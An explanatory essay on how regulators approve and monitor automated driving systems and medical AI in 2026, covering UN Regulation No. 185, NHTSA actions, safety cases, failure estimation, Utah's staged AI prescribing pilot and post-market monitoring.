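In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems that share most of their technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

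Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) sent the formal notice to member countries only on July 30. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026.

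The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, and since then federal agencies have mostly announced plans. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing, and an end to "restrictive deployment caps". NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles (Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

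NHTSA is also replacing its voluntary guidance from 2017. In *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, it promises to release draft chapters one at a time. Possible topics include work zones and emergency responders, both of which Waymo's cars have handled badly. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, so the final guidance is probably at least eight months away, and makers will not have to follow it.

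| | UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the maker must declare | Roads, places, weather, lighting and traffic | None specific to automated driving |
| Evidence of safe driving | A safety case backed by several kinds of tests | The maker decides |
| Who checks before sale | An approval authority | The maker |
| After sale | Monitoring and reports to the authority | Incident reports, investigations and recalls |

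American states fill part of the gap with their own permits. California updated its permit rules in April 2026, including its requirements for data reporting and emergency response. Washington, DC, still doesn't allow automated cars to operate without a driver (Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state and local bans on automated passenger cars and require manufacturers to prepare safety cases. As of August, the Eno Center thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the current session.

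### Declaring where a system should work

Under the UN rules, a maker has to describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The authority then audits the maker's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The audit matters more for the failures in Waymo's recalls. A maker could declare that a car works on freeways in dry weather without mentioning lane closures, but any competent auditor would consider them foreseeable and could ask how the car handles them.

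ISO 21448, an international standard for the car industry, covers systems that behave dangerously without having a fault in the usual sense. It includes a method for dealing with conditions that nobody foresaw. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. One of their examples is a road sign that orders drivers to stop but looks unlike any sign in the network's training data.

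| | The car stops | The car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know about the sign | Tests confirm that the car handles it | Engineers retrain the network or keep the car off those roads |
| Engineers don't know about the sign | The network mistakes it for another sign that means stop | Nobody notices until a car drives past the sign |

If the network mistakes the new sign for another that also means stop, the car stops correctly, but by luck. The error doesn't show up in the car's driving record, and a retrained network might mistake the sign for something else and not stop.

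The standard requires carmakers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor cars in use for risks they missed. Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of road sign will turn up, even though they can't list them in advance for testing. If they have recorded n encounters with signs, and N₁ kinds of sign appeared exactly once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is about N₁/n. The mathematician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

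If 12 kinds of stop sign appeared exactly once in 100,000 recorded encounters, the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is about 0.012%. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each pass 50 stop signs a day would encounter an unfamiliar kind about 24 times a day. The cars might stop at most of these signs, and engineers could test that by inventing unusual ones. But the estimate holds only for roads like those in the recordings, so it could be far too low when the company moves to a new country.

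Abrecht and colleagues add a list of reasons why a network may fail, such as gaps in its training data, so that engineers can look for each one. They report that this approach influenced ISO/PAS 8800, an AI safety standard that was still in preparation when they wrote in 2024.

A declared limit protects people only if the car stays within it. If the maker has ruled out driving in dense fog but the car's fog detector misses 5% of cases, the car will sometimes drive in dense fog anyway. The maker may have no evidence of how the car behaves there, because it had no reason to test conditions it had ruled out.

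In medicine, an intended use can be accurate and still omit a detail that affects how well the AI works. For example, an intended use that named the model of mammography machine would have covered the Aberdeen clinic both before and after the software update that disrupted its AI.

Hospitals could better judge when a medical AI will fail if makers published what their training and test data contained. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the nonprofit patient-safety organization ECRI, wants suppliers to disclose this in something like a nutrition label, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A useful label would give numbers, because "tested on patients of all ages" could mean that three of the patients were over 80. If a label had listed the scanner software versions used in testing, the Aberdeen clinic could have seen that nobody had tested the AI with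 version 1.8.

### Evidence and safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The National Academies give UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, as a good example of how to build one. The standard requires a chain of reasoning from each claim to the evidence, covering design decisions, risks, tests and safeguards. The table shows an invented excerpt from a safety case for freeway driving, with an objection a reviewer might raise to each claim.

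| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes closed lanes | Results on recordings of thousands of different closures | The recordings come from only two cities |
| It stays out even when there is another hazard nearby | Track tests and simulations that combine the two | Real road crews place cones in ways that nobody staged |
| New software will not undo this | The same tests, repeated before each release | A release may change behavior that these tests don't cover |

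A reviewer can criticize an argument broken into claims more easily than a single crash rate, for example by asking for recordings from a third city without rejecting the rest. The main weakness is that the maker writes the case, so any hazard it overlooks will be missing from the table. A reviewer has to notice the omission, which is harder than finding a flaw in a written argument.

The UN rules are built around the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. Makers must use track tests, real driving and simulation, and show that their simulators are credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests. But the rules contain no numerical limits. They state, for example, that the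 system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but do not specify how much evidence would establish this.

The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they define and apply this standard, and does not presume that any one approach is better than another. The choice of approach can determine whether a system passes. On city streets, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they would probably pass a comparison of average crash rates even if careful drivers crashed only half as often as the average driver. It would be much harder to match careful drivers in every situation, because they almost never make mistakes such as driving through a line of cones into a construction zone.

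An approval authority that wanted to find failure conditions would therefore insist on the second kind of comparison, at least for foreseeable hazards. It would also need to define what counts as passing. In September, Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing whether a maker meets them, and some assessments that correspond to no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of documents on vehicle rules). Countries are already discussing amendments for a second phase.

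The United States could not easily copy this approach, because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A rule that a car must stay out of each of 50 specified closures on a test track would meet that requirement better than a rule that its maker must make a convincing case. Fixed tests are also easier to enforce, and makers can't pass them by persuasion. But makers would tune their systems to the 50 published closures. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing only the types of closure and choosing new layouts for each test.

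Newer driving systems make some kinds of evidence harder to produce. Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to deciding how to drive. One concern Japan raises in its paper is the difficulty of finding the root cause of an accident. In a system with separate parts, engineers can check whether the car detected a closed lane before entering it. An end-to-end system may have no separate output that shows this. Its safety case would have to rely more on tests of the whole car, and its maker would need more of these tests to cover combinations of hazards.

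The FDA can clear a medical device because it is similar to one already on the market. For a deep network, similarity is weak evidence of how well it will work, since networks with the same purpose and nearly the same test score can perform very differently elsewhere. Two of Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray networks did equally well in Boston, but one of them failed in Spain. If the other had already been on the market, regulators could not have predicted this failure from the similarity between the two, but a short external validation would have revealed it.

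Generative AI is harder to evaluate because it can make more kinds of error. A network that reports "tumor" or "no tumor" has a sensitivity and a specificity, but a program that writes a radiology report can get the tumor right and put it in the wrong lung, or invent an earlier scan. Evaluators have to decide which of these errors matter before they can count them. In a discussion paper issued on August 18, the FDA (2026) asked for advice on assessing the risks of such devices, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The paper, which sets no new requirements, drew more than 500 responses with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October, American and British regulators were still discussing what a suitable framework would look like (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

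### Who checks the evidence

An outside reviewer is most useful for finding what the maker overlooked, which requires access to the maker's data and enough expertise to question it. Regulation No. 185 assigns this review to an approval authority and also requires regular independent audits of the maker's safety management.

Mutual recognition weakens the check for countries that import the cars. A car approved in one country may be sold in another with different signs and driving habits, which is a textbook case of domain shift. At a UN meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. The importing country's officials, who know the local roads best, may therefore lack the expertise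 to question evidence reviewed by experts who may not know those roads.

The declared operational design domain offers some protection because it includes geographic limits. Under the draft guidance, makers should also take national differences into account when they define a competent and careful driver. An importing country could ask for a few hundred recorded encounters with its own signs and intersections, which would cost little compared with developing the car.

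In the United States, NHTSA usually examines how a car drives only after something has gone wrong. Its reviews before deployment mostly concern the vehicle's design. In July 2026 it let Zoox, whose robotaxis don't look like ordinary cars, operate 2,500 vehicles for two years under enhanced oversight, even though they don't meet every federal standard. Those standards were written for cars with human drivers. In June, for instance, NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard because many automated cars have no brake pedal. A car that kept its pedals and steering wheel would not need such an exemption, even if its software handled road construction badly.

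NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group to develop performance standards for automated vehicles. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, says this should not replace binding federal rules. Industry engineers know the technology best, but they have a reason to prefer tests their own cars already pass.

The new UN rules do not cover driver assistance, so Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would not need a safety case under them. Regulators assume that a human driver will catch the system's mistakes. NHTSA's inquiry into how the system performs in glare and fog is partly about whether drivers get enough warning to do so.

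The hospital buying a medical device is often the last to check it. Schabacker advises hospitals to ask who else uses the device, whether those hospitals have similar patients and staff, and whether an independent group has assessed it. He cites technologies whose performance varies with skin color. He is also skeptical of rules that merely require a clinician to look at the AI's result. A hospital that relies on human review should measure how often reviewers catch serious errors. It could, for example, add 50 old scans with known AI mistakes to the normal workload. If reviewers caught only 20, the hospital would know that human review stops fewer than half of such mistakes.

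### When the software or the world changes

An approval is based on evidence about the system the maker submitted, under the conditions at the time. Waymo's August 2025 software release and the scanner update in Aberdeen each made evidence of this kind out of date within weeks.

A medical device maker can agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes and how it will test them. This suits planned retraining, but it would not have helped in Aberdeen, where another company updated the scanner and the AI stayed the same. To cover such cases, the maker's plan would have to name changes in other companies' equipment that require new tests, and the clinic would have to report those changes to the maker.

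For cars, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators check how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and updates, instead of testing each new model. Companies could then fix known faults without waiting for a new approval each time. But good procedures don't always prevent faults. Waymo had a safety committee and a normal release schedule when it introduced the school-bus fault. As a compromise, regulators could allow updates without new approval if the maker first repeats a set of safety tests and sends them the results.

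The UN rules also require makers to monitor their cars in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. The cars have to store data that investigators can retrieve. In the United States, NHTSA requires incident reports for automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. It is seeking to renew this requirement for three years, while reducing the burden on companies and focusing on safety-critical information (NHTSA). A rule that required companies to report only crashes would not have covered the times Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in the fall of 2026.

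Monitoring could work faster if it counted near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission has tested two measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time left before a collision with an AUC of 0.832. These measures would help detect late braking. But a car that drives into an empty closed lane has plenty of space ahead, so it would score as safe on both. Detecting that failure requires a record of where lanes were closed.

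Monitoring of medical AI is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. He gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals. ECRI has also begun collecting reports of AI problems through its existing network for medical devices.

Staff can report only problems that somebody notices. A nurse may report an alarm that goes off all day, but not a tumor that neither she nor the software saw. The measurement project could find such errors by comparing the AI's results with later diagnoses. It should also record software versions and dates, which the Aberdeen team needed to trace the jump in its AI's results.

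### The first 500 patients in Utah

Regulators can also let a system operate in stages, with less supervision at each one. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

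By the 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 show that it is below 0.6%. If the AI made a mistake with one patient in 100, it would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. The table also gives the limits for a group that makes up 5% of patients, such as people with a particular skin tone. The weekly sample size in the last row is invented.

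| Decisions checked, with no errors | Error rate could still be up to | In a group of 5% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3% | 45% |
| First 500 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 20 a week for a year | 0.3% | 6% |

Five hundred clean results are good evidence about the average patient but poor evidence about smaller groups. The state could learn more about those groups without checking more patients overall by having doctors review every decision in them for longer and review fewer decisions for other patients.

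These limits assume that the doctors notice every mistake. If they notice only 80%, a clean record of 500 allows an error rate of up to 0.75%. Some errors appear only later, such as a treatment that irritates the skin after two weeks, so the doctors would need to follow up with patients to count them.

Weekly samples can detect a later change if it is large. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.5% to 5% after a software update. A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would then contain about one error a week, instead of one every ten weeks. If the state investigated whenever it found two errors within four weeks, it would have about a 90% chance of investigating within the first month. But with 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 200 patients would have received a wrong one by the end of that month.

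An error rate of 0.6% would be alarming for a drug that can kill, but Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah has therefore limited the harm from each mistake as well as the number of mistakes. Passing the same stages would be much weaker evidence of safety for a system that prescribed blood thinners. If one wrong prescription in 10,000 would be too many, doctors would have to check 30,000 without finding an error to be reasonably sure the rate was lower.

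Limits on fleet size serve a similar purpose in driving, but 2,500 vehicles is a large first stage. Waymo's cars each drive about 13,000 miles a quarter. If Zoox's did the same, 2,500 of them would cover 260 million miles in two years, and human drivers at the national rate would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet this size could collect good evidence about average safety within months. NHTSA would do better to start with 50 cars and allow more as the company produces evidence about each hazard, such as closed lanes or school buses, so that few people are exposed in the meantime.

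### Discovering failures before or after approval

In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. This change makes sense because no trial can include every hospital, and no method can determine accuracy from unlabeled data under every possible shift. Software also changes faster than trials finish. The AI in the Swedish mammography trial, for example, was out of date before the full results appeared. And if a system is better than current practice, a long approval process denies people the benefit.

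The objection is that patients and road users may then be harmed by failures before regulators learn of them. Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry after five reports of a fault, and one failure in ten leads to a report. On average, 50 failures will have happened by then. That number is the same whether the fault occurs once in 1,000 trips or once in a million, because a rarer fault takes longer to produce five reports. More failures will happen while the maker works on a remedy.

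Engineers can produce the same 50 failures on a test track with foam dummies and empty school buses. When a hazard is foreseeable, finding the fault only after approval therefore saves the maker some money but moves the risk to road workers and others who, unlike participants in a clinical trial, never consented to it.

Stricter approval would not have helped much with a hazard that nobody foresaw, because nobody would have tested for it. Monitoring is the only way to find such a hazard, and quick detection matters most. Cars and sepsis software are fairly well suited to monitoring, because a dangerous error is often discovered within days.

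Suppose a cancer screening site sees 13,000 women a year, with eight cancers per 1,000, and an update makes its AI-supported reading miss an extra 10% of those cancers. About ten more women a year would be wrongly told they don't have cancer. If the site learned of the problem only from cancers diagnosed over the next two years, about 20 women would be affected before it reacted. Testing the update first on stored scans of known cancers could reveal the problem before any of these women were screened. A regulator could reasonably require this test before an update and leave rarer problems to monitoring.

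Harvey cautions that monitoring requirements help only if they are enforced by regulators and funded, and that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. Someone also needs the power to act on the results. California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the company needs a state permit to drive there. Schabacker urges hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who may override it, who may suspend it across a whole unit, and who determines when it is safe to switch back on.
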